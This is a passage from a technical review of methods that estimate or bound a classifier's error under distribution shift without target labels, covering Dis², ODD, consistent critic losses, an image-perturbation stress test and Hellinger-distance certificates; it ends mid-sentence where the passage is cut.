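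Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the remaining failures of Dis² differ in kind from those of the corrected estimators. If the assumption behind Dis² holds for a source and target pair, the bound fails only when the random samples are unrepresentative. New samples from the same pair would probably give a valid bound, and the user can make failure rarer by choosing a smaller delta.

A corrected estimator can fail because its unstated condition is false for the target distribution. Suppose ATC predicts an error of 20%, the correction raises the prediction to 30%, and the true error is 45%. A larger sample would make the prediction more precise, but it would still be 15 points too low. Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that some shifts are "unsuitable" for these estimators, and that nobody can currently identify those shifts in advance.

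Dis² can fail in the same way, as it did on adversarially trained models. But its assumption is explicit, so a user can sometimes predict where it will fail. To tell a sampling failure from a systematic one, a researcher could repeatedly draw fresh labelled samples from the pair that failed. A systematic failure would recur in most draws, while a sampling failure would rarely recur.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

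Later researchers have added information that confidence misses. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 label-free measures. Some of them use *dispersity*, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions across the classes. A model that confidently puts every image in the same class has low dispersity.

Their best measure is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of a table of the model's probabilities, with one row per input and one column per class. The sum is large when the predictions are both confident and spread across classes. With four inputs and two classes, the scaled norm is 1 if the model confidently assigns two inputs to each class and 0.71 if it confidently assigns all four to one class, although average confidence is 100% in both cases. If every probability is 50%, the norm is 0.5.

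Deng and colleagues score each measure by how closely its relationship with true accuracy fits a straight line over many test sets, using R², where 1 is a perfect fit. The nuclear norm averaged 0.98 and COT 0.97, compared with 0.89 for ATC and 0.87 for DoC. The confidence-based measures were less consistent. On a task with 200 bird species, ATC's R² was 0.97 for one network and 0.46 for another.

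A high R², like the correlations in the discourse-parsing study, does not show that the predictions are valid or even close to the truth. Converting the nuclear norm into a predicted accuracy also requires fitting a line with labelled test sets, and a line fitted to one group of shifts may not fit another.

Deng and colleagues also rank different models on the same target. On the tumour task, the rank correlation with accuracy at the new hospital across 45 models was only 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC, compared with 0.68 for COT and 0.77 for the nuclear norm. Dispersity becomes misleading when the true class frequencies are very uneven, because an accurate model should then make uneven predictions. On versions of ImageNet with uneven classes, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent, while average confidence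 and DoC remained reliable.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) also addresses uneven classes. Networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so no single temperature or threshold can suit both. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class on labelled source data and combines several confidence scores. It also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds. This matters in medicine, because if only 5% of patches contain tumour, a model that labels every patch healthy is 95% accurate.

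Li and colleagues report that, across 6,572 test settings, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image). These figures are reductions in average error, not validity rates. The method's class-specific parameters also still have to carry over from source to target.

In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) estimate a text classifier's accuracy as the share of its answers that a second model judges correct. They tested this on offensive-language detection in tweets from 15 US cities and on sentiment in 15 categories of Amazon reviews, with classifiers that included the language models GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Using a large language model as the second model worked better than using measures of drift between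 datasets.

Rammouz and colleagues score the methods by rank correlation because they want to know which domains will give the worst results. They report no validity rate. In a separate test, they added artificial errors to the classifier's answers. The rankings became more reliable as the accuracy gap between domains widened and when the second model's judgements matched the classifier's real mistakes. A user can't check either condition without labels.

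If labels are expensive but obtainable, a user can avoid much of this uncertainty. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that needs less compute to choose the examples most worth labelling, then measures the large model's performance on those. It reports more effective evaluation with less data than standard practice, and it also estimates the error of each evaluation as it runs.

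### When an estimate is the better choice

An estimate suits decisions in which overestimating the error is as harmful as underestimating it. A hospital that schedules pathologists to correct a model's output wastes their time if the predicted error is too high and falls behind if it is too low. If these problems are about equally serious, MAE is the appropriate score, and ATC's MAE of 6.7 points is less than half of Dis²'s 15 points.

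The five-pair example penalized underestimates of the error k times as heavily as overestimates. Under the same penalty, ATC averages about 0.8 + 5.9k on the non-adversarial cases. Dis² averages about 15, which depends little on k because Dis² almost never underestimates the error. ATC therefore keeps its advantage until k reaches about 2.4.

Other methods do better than both at intermediate values of k. Dis² without its concentration term overtakes ATC at a k of about 1.4. COT with a correction for 90% validity has the lowest penalty from somewhere between 3 and 4 up to about 7, although choosing its correction requires labelled data from other shifts. Above 7, the full Dis² bound is best. These values come from averages over one testbed, and a user who expects more severe shifts should switch to the bound at a lower k.

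ATC's raw predictions were too low in 70% of the cases, so adding ATC's median shortfall to every prediction would have reduced its MAE on the same testbed. The raw prediction is therefore not the best available guess, even when predicting too high is as bad as predicting too low.

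## Tightening the bound where source and target overlap

In the Dis² bound, the concentration term accounts for about two-thirds of the mean slack and the critic for the rest. *ODD*, a 2025 paper by Aayush Mishra and Anqi Liu, introduces a method meant to reduce the critic's share. The method, called "overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy", trains the critic with less weight on disagreeing with the model on target inputs that look like source inputs.

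### Training that pulls the critic both ways

The critic's two training objectives, agreement on the source and disagreement on the target, conflict only when source and target inputs look alike. For example, some patches from a new hospital may look just like patches from the old ones, and training then pushes the critic to both agree and disagree on nearly identical images. If such images are equally common in source and target, disagreeing on them raises both disagreement rates by the same amount and leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Mishra and Liu argue that the conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that are more pessimistic than necessary.

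Instability alone would not loosen the bound, because a critic that falls short of the largest discrepancy lowers it. Marchant and colleagues attribute this opposite effect to the overlap. A stronger argument for ODD is that the user already has labels for source inputs in the overlap. If the model is right on nearly all of them, and the same rule labels both hospitals' patches, a critic that disagrees with the model there contradicts the known labels.

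### The assumption about errors in the overlap

Mishra and Liu define the overlap as the set of inputs whose probability density is above some threshold in both source and target. They split the discrepancy into a part inside the overlap and a part outside it, and ODD is the outside part. Suppose a critic disagrees with the model on 30% of target inputs (22 points outside the overlap and 8 inside) and on 7% of source inputs (1 point outside and 6 inside). The full discrepancy is 23 points, of which 21 come from outside the overlap and 2 from inside.

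The bound needs two assumptions:

- Inside the overlap, the model's target error is no higher than its source error.
- Outside the overlap, the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels.

The target error is the source error plus the true labels' discrepancy, inside and outside the overlap. The first assumption makes the inside part zero or negative, and the second replaces the outside part with something measurable:

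target error ≤ source error + measured discrepancy outside the overlap + concentration term

The ODD bound has the same concentration term as Dis². Unlike the paper's more general version of Dis², it requires source and target to share a labelling rule.

The first assumption is demanding because it compares errors in the overlap as a share of all source or target examples, rather than as error rates within the overlap. Suppose the overlap contains 20% of source patches and 60% of target patches, and the model errs on 10% of the overlapping patches from each. Those errors add 2 percentage points to the source error and 6 to the target error, so the assumption fails even though the model is equally accurate on source and target patches in the overlap.

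### The weighted loss

Estimating the density of images is difficult, so Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier instead. Let w(x) be its probability that input x comes from the target. The critic's loss becomes

average agreement loss on the source + average of w(x) × disagreement loss on the target

A target input that looks nothing like the source inputs has a weight near 1, so its loss is almost unchanged. Target inputs that resemble source inputs have lower weights while the source inputs keep their full weight, so training now favours agreement in the overlap. Mishra and Liu also tried reducing the weight of overlapping source inputs, which raised the MAE only from 12.2 to 12.4 points.

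A simplified calculation shows which inputs are affected. It assumes that source and target samples are equal in size, the domain classifier's probabilities are exact, and training counts disagreements directly. For an input with a 55% chance of coming from the target, disagreeing under Dis² adds 0.55 to the training objective and subtracts 0.45, so the critic should disagree. Under ODD, the amount added falls to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, so the critic should agree. The critic therefore switches from agreeing to disagreeing at a probability of about 62% instead of 50%. Disagreeing on inputs between those two probabilities would have raised the full discrepancy slightly, and ODD loses that increase.

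The bound depends on the domain classifier. If the classifier overfits and recognises every target input, all the weights are close to 1 and ODD reduces to Dis². If it cannot separate the domains and returns 50% for everything, it halves the weight on disagreement even for unfamiliar inputs, and the bound may be too low. In Mishra and Liu's design, the classifier was right 71% of the time on average across datasets, and its probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points.

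### Four thousand synthetic datasets

To vary the overlap directly, Mishra and Liu drew source and target points from two bell-shaped distributions in the plane. They moved the target's centre towards the source's by a random fraction of the distance between them, from 0 to 1 (a shared centre). They labelled both domains using the same curved, slightly noisy boundary. They drew 100 fractions and repeated the experiment 40 times, which gave 4,000 datasets, each with about 2,000 training points and 1,250 validation points per domain. The model, critic and domain classifier were small neural networks.

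ODD had less slack than Dis² on average, and its advantage grew with the overlap. As the overlap increased, the Dis² critics began to disagree with the model on the source, while the ODD critics continued to agree with it. At high overlap, the Dis² critics also disagreed with the model on much more of the target. For both kinds of critic, the full discrepancy and the part outside the overlap differed by less than 0.01%. The tighter bound therefore came from choosing a different critic, and leaving the overlap out of the sum made almost no difference.

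These datasets suit ODD because the same boundary determines the labels in both domains. The results are averages over 20 ranges of overlap, with about 200 datasets in each, so they don't show how many individual bounds failed. With 1,250 examples per domain and delta at 1%, the concentration term adds 9.6 points to both bounds, which could hide a critic that is too optimistic. Mishra and Liu cite the experiment as support for their assumption about the overlap, but the near-zero difference they report is for the critics, and the assumption is about the true labels.

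### Results on the benchmarks

For real data, Mishra and Liu reused the trained networks that Rosenfeld and Garg had released and trained new critics for both methods. They list ten of the eleven image datasets, leaving out the tumour patches, with 30 shifts in total. With three non-adversarial training methods, this gives 90 cases. The original Dis² percentages also imply 90 cases, so the tumour data may be missing from those scores too.

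Mishra and Liu added one text dataset, CivilComments, which makes 91 non-adversarial cases. The table gives results with delta at 1%. MAE and average shortfall among violations are in percentage points.

| Critic's input | Training | Method | Validity rate | MAE | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Non-adversarial | Dis² | 100% | 28.4 | No violations |
| Features | Non-adversarial | ODD | 98.9% | 25.4 | 3.1 |
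| Logits | Non-adversarial | Dis² | 98.9% | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| Logits | Non-adversarial | ODD | 93.4% | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| Logits, no concentration term | Non-adversarial | Dis² | 68.1% | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Logits, no concentration term | Non-adversarial | ODD | 49.5% | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Features | Adversarial | Dis² | 100% | 18.9 | No violations |
| Features | Adversarial | ODD | 93.3% | 16.6 | 3.2 |
| Logits | Adversarial | Dis² | 75.0% | 8.8 | 5.0 |
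| Logits | Adversarial | ODD | 73.3% | 7.4 | 7.4 |

On logits with non-adversarial training, ODD reduced the MAE by 3.4 points but raised the number of violations from one to six. Based on the scores, the critic's contribution to the mean slack appears to have fallen from about 5 points to 1.3, while the concentration term contributed about 10 points under both methods. A better critic could therefore remove little more of the mean slack. Without the concentration term, the ODD prediction was high enough to bound the error in only 45 of the 91 cases.

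In CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the target consists of comments labelled with the identity "black", the model's error rose from about 25% on the source to 35% on the target. Dis² gave a bound of about 42% and ODD gave one of about 37%, so both were valid and ODD's was much closer. Both bounds include a concentration term, which is about 3.6 points with about 9,000 validation examples per domain. Without it, ODD would have predicted an error of about 33%, which is too low, while Dis² would still have been valid at about 38%.

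After domain-adversarial training, the domain classifier can overestimate how much source and target overlap because their features are similar. With critics on the full features, ODD failed in four of the 60 adversarial cases and Dis² in none, so switching to features is a less reliable remedy with ODD than with Dis².

### Comparing the bounds pair by pair

A few large improvements can improve an average, so Mishra and Liu also compared the two bounds pair by pair. The table divides the 91 non-adversarial cases by which logit bound was valid. The counts follow from the validity rates and the fact that the two bounds never failed together.

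| Outcome | Cases | Mean slack, Dis² (points) | Mean slack, ODD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both valid | 84 | 16.1 | 12.3 |
| Only Dis² valid | 6 | 5.4 | −2.5 |
| Only ODD valid | 1 | −1.7 | 0.3 |

Where both bounds held, ODD was 3.8 points tighter on average. In the six cases where only ODD failed, it had lowered the bound by 7.9 points, although the Dis² bound was only 5.4 points above the measured error. Large reductions are expected in cases selected because ODD failed, but they show that ODD doesn't reliably limit its tightening to bounds that are loose enough. In the one remaining case, the Dis² bound fell below the measured error, and ODD's higher bound held.

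On a plot of the individual cases, ODD improved little on Dis² where the model's target accuracy was low and much more where it was high. Most of ODD's overestimates of accuracy were at intermediate target accuracies. Mishra and Liu attribute this pattern to overlap, which they expect to be greater when accuracy is high, but they don't plot the bounds against measured overlap.

They also ran a paired t-test of whether the average difference in slack could plausibly be zero. The t statistic was −5.62 on all predictions and −5.47 on those where both bounds were valid, with p-values of about 2 and 4 in ten million. These p-values are too small because the cases are not independent. More importantly, the test shows only that ODD gives lower bounds on average. Subtracting about 3 points from every Dis² bound would produce an even stronger result, since the difference would be the same on every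 pair. Restricting the test to valid predictions doesn't help, because that removes the cases in which lowering the bound made it invalid.

### Two inconsistent figures

Mishra and Liu write that the t-test covered 94 predictions, of which 89 were valid for both methods. These numbers do not fit the benchmark table, where all non-adversarial validity rates correspond to counts out of 91. Six ODD violations and one Dis² violation in a different case leave 84 cases valid for both. Weighting the averages in the split by 84, 6 and 1 also gives the reported overall MAE for Dis² of 15.25 points.

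The mismatch most likely arose because the t-test used predictions from a different run. Other differences also suggest several runs: ODD's average shortfall is 2.9 points in the benchmark table but 2.5 in the split, and its MAE is 11.9 points in the main results but 12.2 in the appendix. The mismatch is probably not a misprint, because the reported p-values fit tests on 94 and 89 predictions better than tests on 91 and 84. Three extra cases can't explain it either, since they would raise the number valid for both to 87 at most. The evidence that ODD's bounds are lower doesn't depend on which count is right, but 93.4% is the validity rate to use, because the rest of the benchmark table supports it.

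The second inconsistency is in the average shortfall of Dis² on logits, which is 1.7 points here and 0.1 in Rosenfeld and Garg's results. Dis² had only one violation in each study, so each average is the shortfall of a single bound. Training new critics from random starting points could easily move one bound by 1.6 points or make a different case fail, so the two figures are compatible. Neither is a reliable estimate of how far Dis² falls short when it fails.

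### Whether ODD is a better bound

With delta at 1%, a bound whose assumptions hold should fail in at most about one of 91 cases, but ODD failed in six. If the cases were independent, that many failures would occur by chance about once in 3,000 trials. Mishra and Liu write that ODD "marginally overshoots" the allowance for a small range of delta, but they do not give the range's endpoints. According to the benchmark table, the range includes a delta of 1%, where ODD's violation rate of 6.6% is well above the 1% allowed.

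They suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. They tested seven classifier designs, and the MAE varied only from 12.2 to 12.8 points. However, they don't report validity rates for these designs, so the test can't show whether a better classifier would prevent the violations.

ODD may still offer a better trade-off than other ways of relaxing Dis². Rosenfeld and Garg's validity score, at a threshold of 0.9, gave a higher MAE (13 points) and a lower validity rate (88%) than ODD. ATC with a correction for 90% validity came closer, with an MAE of 11.7 points, but its violations were on average more than twice as large as ODD's. ODD also needs no labelled data from other shifts.

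The most direct comparison would be between ODD and Dis² at a larger delta, which shrinks the concentration term. A delta of about 15% would give Dis² the same mean slack as ODD at 1%. If Dis² then failed in more than 6.6% of cases, ODD would be the better bound at that level of slack. If it failed less often, users could get an equally tight bound that holds more often by raising delta in Dis². Rosenfeld and Garg found that the violation rate stayed at or below delta, so either outcome is possible.

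At a delta of 1%, the choice between the two depends on the penalty for optimism. ODD has the lower average penalty until k reaches about 20. This estimate is based on only seven violations, one for Dis² and six for ODD, so the true crossover could be far from 20. Dis² is the better choice for a user who needs the failure rate to stay near the stated 1%.

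## When a bound is tight because its optimizer fell short

Poor training can make the critic less pessimistic, which *ODD* does deliberately. The Dis² bound holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. If training stops well short of the largest discrepancy a critic could reach, the bound is lower and so looks tighter.

Suppose a model errs on 8% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, and the concentration term is 3 points. The true labels then have a discrepancy of 22 points. The table shows the bound for three critics.

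| Critic's discrepancy | Bound on target error | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 46% | 16 points |
| 20 points | 31% | 1 point |
| 12 points | 23% | −7 points |

The first critic is the best trained, but its bound has the largest absolute error. The second critic's bound looks excellent, but its discrepancy is too small and only the concentration term keeps the bound valid. The third critic's bound is invalid, yet still closer to the true error than the first's. A user without target labels can't tell which of these critics they have trained, because the largest achievable discrepancy is unknown.

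Marchant and colleagues argue that the losses used to train critics have a fault of this kind, which remains even with perfect training and unlimited data.

### Surrogate losses and Bayes consistency

Gradient-based training can't maximise the discrepancy directly, so researchers minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that is supposed to be low when the discrepancy is high. The standard surrogate for agreement on the source is cross-entropy, −log(q), where q is the probability the critic gives to the model's label. There is no standard surrogate for disagreement on the target.

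A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if minimizing it always optimizes the true objective as well. The definition allows any function as a critic and assumes unlimited data, so only the surrogate itself can cause a shortfall. If a surrogate is not Bayes consistent, then on some distributions the critic that minimizes it does not maximize the discrepancy.

Consistency is a weaker property than users need, because real critics are linear and are trained on finite samples. Marchant and colleagues call consistency a first step and note that nobody has yet proved the corresponding result for the restricted classes of deep networks used in practice.

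### The inputs where the earlier losses fail

If the critic is unrestricted, each input can be considered separately. Let r be the ratio of source density to target density at an input. Disagreeing with the model there raises disagreement on each distribution in proportion to its density at that input, so the critic should disagree if r is below 1 and agree if r is above 1.

Marchant and colleagues show that, with K classes, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate disagrees with the model only if r is below K/(2K − 2). With ten classes this threshold is about 0.56, so on inputs with r between 0.56 and 1, the critic agrees with the model even though disagreeing would raise the discrepancy.

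The threshold comes from a mismatch between the two losses. With this surrogate, the best critic gives the same score to every class except the model's, so it changes its answer where all ten scores are equal. There, cross-entropy pushes the score for the model's label up with a strength of (1 − 1/10)r = 0.9r, and the disagreement loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.5. The score falls only if 0.9r is less than 0.5, which again gives a threshold of 0.56.

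For example, suppose a group of similar inputs makes up 20% of the source and 30% of the target, so r is 0.67 for each of them. A critic that disagrees with the model on the whole group gains 30 points of disagreement on the target and loses 20 points on the source, for a net gain of 10 points. The surrogate's best critic agrees with the model on the whole group, so it misses this gain.

The affected range grows with the number of classes. The table also covers the loss in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023). That loss is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes.

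| Classes | Affected values of r, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Affected values of r, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.11 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

The range depends on how heavily training weights the two losses. Rosenfeld and Garg include a factor of 1/ln 2, about 1.44, in their disagreement loss, but Marchant and colleagues leave it out. With that factor and ordinary cross-entropy, the range for ten classes shrinks to about 0.80 to 1. By the same calculation, a factor of 1.8 would eliminate the range, so reweighting the existing loss could fix much of the problem.

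### The replacement loss

Marchant and colleagues keep cross-entropy for agreement and propose a mirror image of it for disagreement:

disagreement loss = −log(1 − q)

This loss is low when the critic gives the model's label a low probability q, regardless of how it divides the rest among the other classes. At an input with density ratio r, the combined loss is proportional to −r log(q) − log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = r/(1 + r). This value is above one half exactly when r is above 1, so with two classes the critic correctly agrees with the model where r is above 1 and disagrees where r is below 1. The earlier losses are equivalent to this one when there are two classes, so they give the same result.

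Marchant and colleagues state that the new surrogate is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof has a gap when there are more than two. It assumes that the critic's top-ranked label has a probability above one half. With r = 0.67 and ten classes, the best value of q, the critic's probability for the model's label, is 0.4. If the critic gives the remaining 0.6 to a single other class, it disagrees with the model. If it spreads the 0.6 evenly, each of the nine other classes gets less than 0.07, and the model's label still ranks first. Both critics have the same loss, but only the first maximises the discrepancy, which contradicts the consistency claim as stated.

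The new loss may still work better in practice because it raises each alternative's score in proportion to the probability that the alternative already has. A leading alternative therefore tends to pull further ahead during training. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss raises all the alternatives equally, although only one has to overtake the model's label for the critic to disagree. This argument concerns typical training runs, so support for the new loss comes mainly from experiments.

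### The rerun on 130 combinations

Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original code on 130 combinations of shift and model, covering all eleven image datasets and all five training methods. For each combination, they trained critics on the logits with the old loss and with the new one, then compared the discrepancies.

The new loss reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the combinations. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other, gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The combinations share datasets and models, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value implies, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The test compares only two losses, and both could fall well short of the largest achievable discrepancy.

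In the remaining combinations, roughly a fifth, the new loss did the same as or worse than the old one. Users can train critics with both losses and keep the larger held-out discrepancy, because the bound applies to a critic regardless of how it was trained. This is at least as safe as using either loss alone.

Marchant and colleagues also compared the violation rate with delta, the allowed rate. The new loss had the lower violation rate at most values of delta, but both losses exceeded delta when it was small. This may not contradict Rosenfeld and Garg's finding that violations stayed within delta, because that finding covered only models trained without domain-adversarial training, a method that undermines the bound's assumption.

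The appendix to the rerun suggests that domain-adversarial models account for the difference. It reports more violations for them than for the other models and gives counts of 13 for the old loss and 6 for the new one, apparently for the domain-adversarial models alone. If the 130 combinations divide evenly among the five training methods, 52 of them are domain-adversarial, and the old loss has a violation rate of 25% on these. Rosenfeld and Garg found the same rate for such models, with 15 violations in 60 cases.

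With all the models pooled, the violation rate is far above 1% in both studies. In the rerun, 13 violations among 130 combinations is 10%, and 6 violations would be about 5%. Rosenfeld and Garg's results, pooled the same way, give 16 violations in 150 cases, or 11%. Marchant and colleagues do not specify which models their comparison with delta includes. They mention leaving domain-adversarial models out of a different plot, so the comparison with delta probably includes them. If it does, the two studies agree, and the rerun is not evidence that the bound fails too often for ordinary models.

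The new loss's clearest benefit in the rerun is on domain-adversarial models, where it appears to have prevented about half of the violations. For other models, Rosenfeld and Garg had found only one violation in 90 cases, so a larger discrepancy mostly just loosens the bound.

A larger discrepancy also helps detect harmful shifts. The test raises an alarm if a critic can disagree with the model unusually often on new data. Marchant and colleagues compared their loss with that of Ginsberg and colleagues on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only 10 target records, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.91 with their loss and 0.82 with Ginsberg's. With 50 records, detection was close to perfect with both losses.

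### How false tightness looks in the results

A second experiment by Marchant and colleagues shows how much slack the bounds have. They trained new models on source images in the ordinary way, using most of the same datasets plus iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from camera traps. For each source-target pair, they trained 30 critics from random starting points and kept the best. Their appendix gives the measured error and the bounds from three losses for 17 pairs. The scores below are calculated from those figures for unaltered target images.

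| Disagreement loss | MAE (points) | Valid bounds | Bounds of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 12.6 | 12 of 17 | 0 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 32.4 | 17 of 17 | 3 |
| Marchant and colleagues | 41.7 | 16 of 17 | 7 |

Ginsberg and colleagues' loss has the lowest MAE by a wide margin. But it also produced the smallest discrepancy on every pair, and its bounds fell below the measured error on five of them, by 8 points on average. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore comes from critics that were too weak.

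On the unaltered images, the new loss gives looser bounds on average than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, and seven of its bounds don't exclude any error rate. Its one violation was on Entity-13, where the measured error was 46.5% and the bound was 44.2%. Optimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss happened to produce a more pessimistic critic for that pair, which gave a valid bound of 48.4%. Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into any single pair, because they ran each one only once and several steps are random.

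Rosenfeld and Garg's loss had an MAE of 32.4 points. On CIFAR-100 with altered contrast, for instance, the model's measured error was 33%, but Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave a bound of 94% and the new loss gave 100%. The MAE of 32.4 points is also more than twice the roughly 15 points for the original study's logit critics, but the results aren't directly comparable because the exact models and data splits from that study were unavailable.

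### Altering the target images

This experiment was mainly a stress test. Rosenfeld and Garg's case for the bound assumes that nobody chooses the target to defeat a particular model. Marchant and colleagues violate that assumption by altering target images to push the measured error as far above the bound as possible.

The attack alters 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, or about 1.6%. It takes 20 steps. Each step adjusts the images so that the model makes more mistakes and the critic agrees with the model more often, then trains the critic further on the altered data. The attacker needs the true labels and the model's internal scores.

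The table shows what happened to three of the pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Images altered | Measured error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 0 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| | 12.5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| | 25 | 21.9 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| | 50 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 28.5 |
| Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0 | 47.1 | 74.5 | 95.3 |
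| | 12.5 | 52.8 | 71.5 | 90.6 |
| | 25 | 59.4 | 70.0 | 90.1 |
| | 50 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 92.5 |
| Entity-13, other subclasses | 0 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| | 12.5 | 51.9 | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| | 25 | 57.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| | 50 | 69.7 | 44.9 | 47.0 |

The measured error rises steeply as the attack covers more images, but the bounds barely move. On the first target, the error almost quadruples, while the bound from the new loss ends about where it started. A likely reason is that the critics' only input is the model's output scores. If the model gives an altered image the scores of a typical source image from the wrong class, a critic can't disagree with the model on that image without also disagreeing on the source.

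Bounds from the new loss failed less often. With a quarter of the images altered, they failed on two of the 17 pairs, compared with six for Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. With half altered, bounds from Rosenfeld and Garg's loss failed on all four CIFAR-10 targets and both satellite targets, while bounds from the new loss failed on only one of these six. The attacks in these results targeted a critic trained with the new loss, so the test did not favour that loss.

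Part of this robustness comes from bounds that were too high to be informative. On the Office-Home clip-art images, both losses gave a bound of 100% at every level of attack, which is valid however the images are altered. On the satellite images, the new loss's bound stayed valid because it started 48 points above the measured error. The CIFAR-10 results with a quarter of the images altered are more impressive, since the new loss's bound was valid and only about 2 points above the measured error, while the old loss's bound was 3 points below it.

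Marchant and colleagues conclude that a better loss doesn't guarantee that the bound's assumption holds. Natural shifts are unlikely to resemble this attack, so its violation rates can't be used to estimate those on a new hospital's scans. They do matter where someone could tamper with the inputs.

### Too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu think that Dis² critics disagree with the model too often where source and target overlap, which makes the bound needlessly loose. Marchant and colleagues think that, with more than two classes, the critics disagree too seldom in that region and can make the bound invalid.

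The calculation for ten classes shows how much the two remedies differ. It assumes equal samples, unrestricted critics and an exact domain classifier, and omits the factor of 1/ln 2. To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with the model wherever an input is more than 50% likely to come from the target. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, it starts to disagree only at 64%. *ODD*'s weights raise this threshold to 72%, which widens the gap above 50% that Marchant and colleagues want to close.

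Marchant and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses may explain the unstable training that Mishra and Liu reported, but this can't be the whole explanation. In Mishra and Liu's synthetic datasets, a single boundary determines the labels, so there are only two classes, and the losses are then equivalent. A simpler cause is the conflict that Mishra and Liu describe between agreeing and disagreeing on similar inputs, which arises whichever loss is used.

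Which side is right depends on Mishra and Liu's assumption that, inside the overlap, the model's errors make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. If the assumption holds, the true labels add nothing to the discrepancy there. A critic can then agree with the model throughout the overlap and still give a large enough discrepancy for the bound to hold, provided it accounts for the errors outside. The critic therefore doesn't need to maximise the full discrepancy. If the assumption fails, the bound holds only if the critic disagrees with the model somewhere in the overlap or there is enough slack elsewhere.

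The inputs in the earlier example make up 20% of the source and 30% of the target. If the same rule labels both, as the tested versions of both bounds require, and the model errs on 10% of these inputs in each, those errors account for 2 points of source error and 3 points of target error. The true labels therefore add 1 point to the discrepancy. A critic that maximises the discrepancy adds 10 points, which is too pessimistic by 9, while one that agrees with the model adds none, which is too optimistic by 1.

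The model's errors add to the true discrepancy where the target is denser than the source, and subtract from it where the source is denser. Mishra and Liu's assumption therefore holds if the errors in the overlap fall mainly where the source is denser. This is plausible, because a model has more training examples there, but it isn't guaranteed.

The source inputs in this overlap region have labels, which neither critic uses. If the labelling rule is the same in source and target, the user can count the model's mistakes on these inputs and reweight the counts by the density ratio. In the example, this would give the correct figure of 1 point. For images, though, the density ratio is hard to estimate.

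The benchmark results partly support both sides. For models without domain-adversarial training, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave valid bounds in nearly every case, so a more pessimistic critic would mostly loosen them. *ODD*'s six violations in 91 such cases suggest that making the critic agree with the model throughout the overlap can make the bound too low, though an inaccurate domain classifier or errors outside the overlap could also have caused them. Marchant and colleagues didn't include *ODD* in their experiments. A direct test would be to measure, on labelled benchmarks, how much the true labels add to the discrepancy inside the overlap for each pair.

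## Bounds that take the size of the shift as an input

Dis² and *ODD* compute a bound for one particular target from its unlabelled inputs. A *certificate* instead covers every target up to a chosen distance from the source:

if distance(source, target) ≤ d, then target error ≤ f(d)

The function f depends on how the model performs on labelled source data. The user supplies d, the size of the shift, and needs no target data. The classical bounds also contain a distance, the H-divergence, but it ignores labels, so those bounds also need lambda. Certificates avoid lambda by including the labels in the distance or by assuming that labels don't change.

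Researchers usually test a certificate by shifting labelled data by increasing amounts and plotting the certified and measured values against the shift size d. If the proof is correct and d is accurate, only sampling error can put a measured value on the wrong side of the certified one. The plot therefore mainly tests how loose the certificate is.

### A certificate from the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance. If p and q are the source and target probabilities of each combination of input and label, then

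d² = 1 − sum of √(p × q) over all combinations

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Most earlier certificates used a different distance and required a smooth model. Computing how smooth an ordinary neural network is can be intractable. The largest dataset that Weber and colleagues list for the earlier certificates is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their certificate treats the model as a black box. It needs only an upper limit on the loss and the loss's mean and variance on the source.

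The proof represents each distribution as a unit vector whose coordinates are the square roots of its probabilities. The cosine of the angle between the source and target vectors is 1 − d². Multiplying each coordinate of the source vector by the loss gives a third vector. The matrix of inner products among the three vectors, called a Gram matrix, can't have a negative determinant. This restricts the one unknown entry, the inner product of the target vector and the third vector, and a further inequality turns the restriction into a bound on the target's mean loss.

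For an error rate, the resulting formula simplifies to

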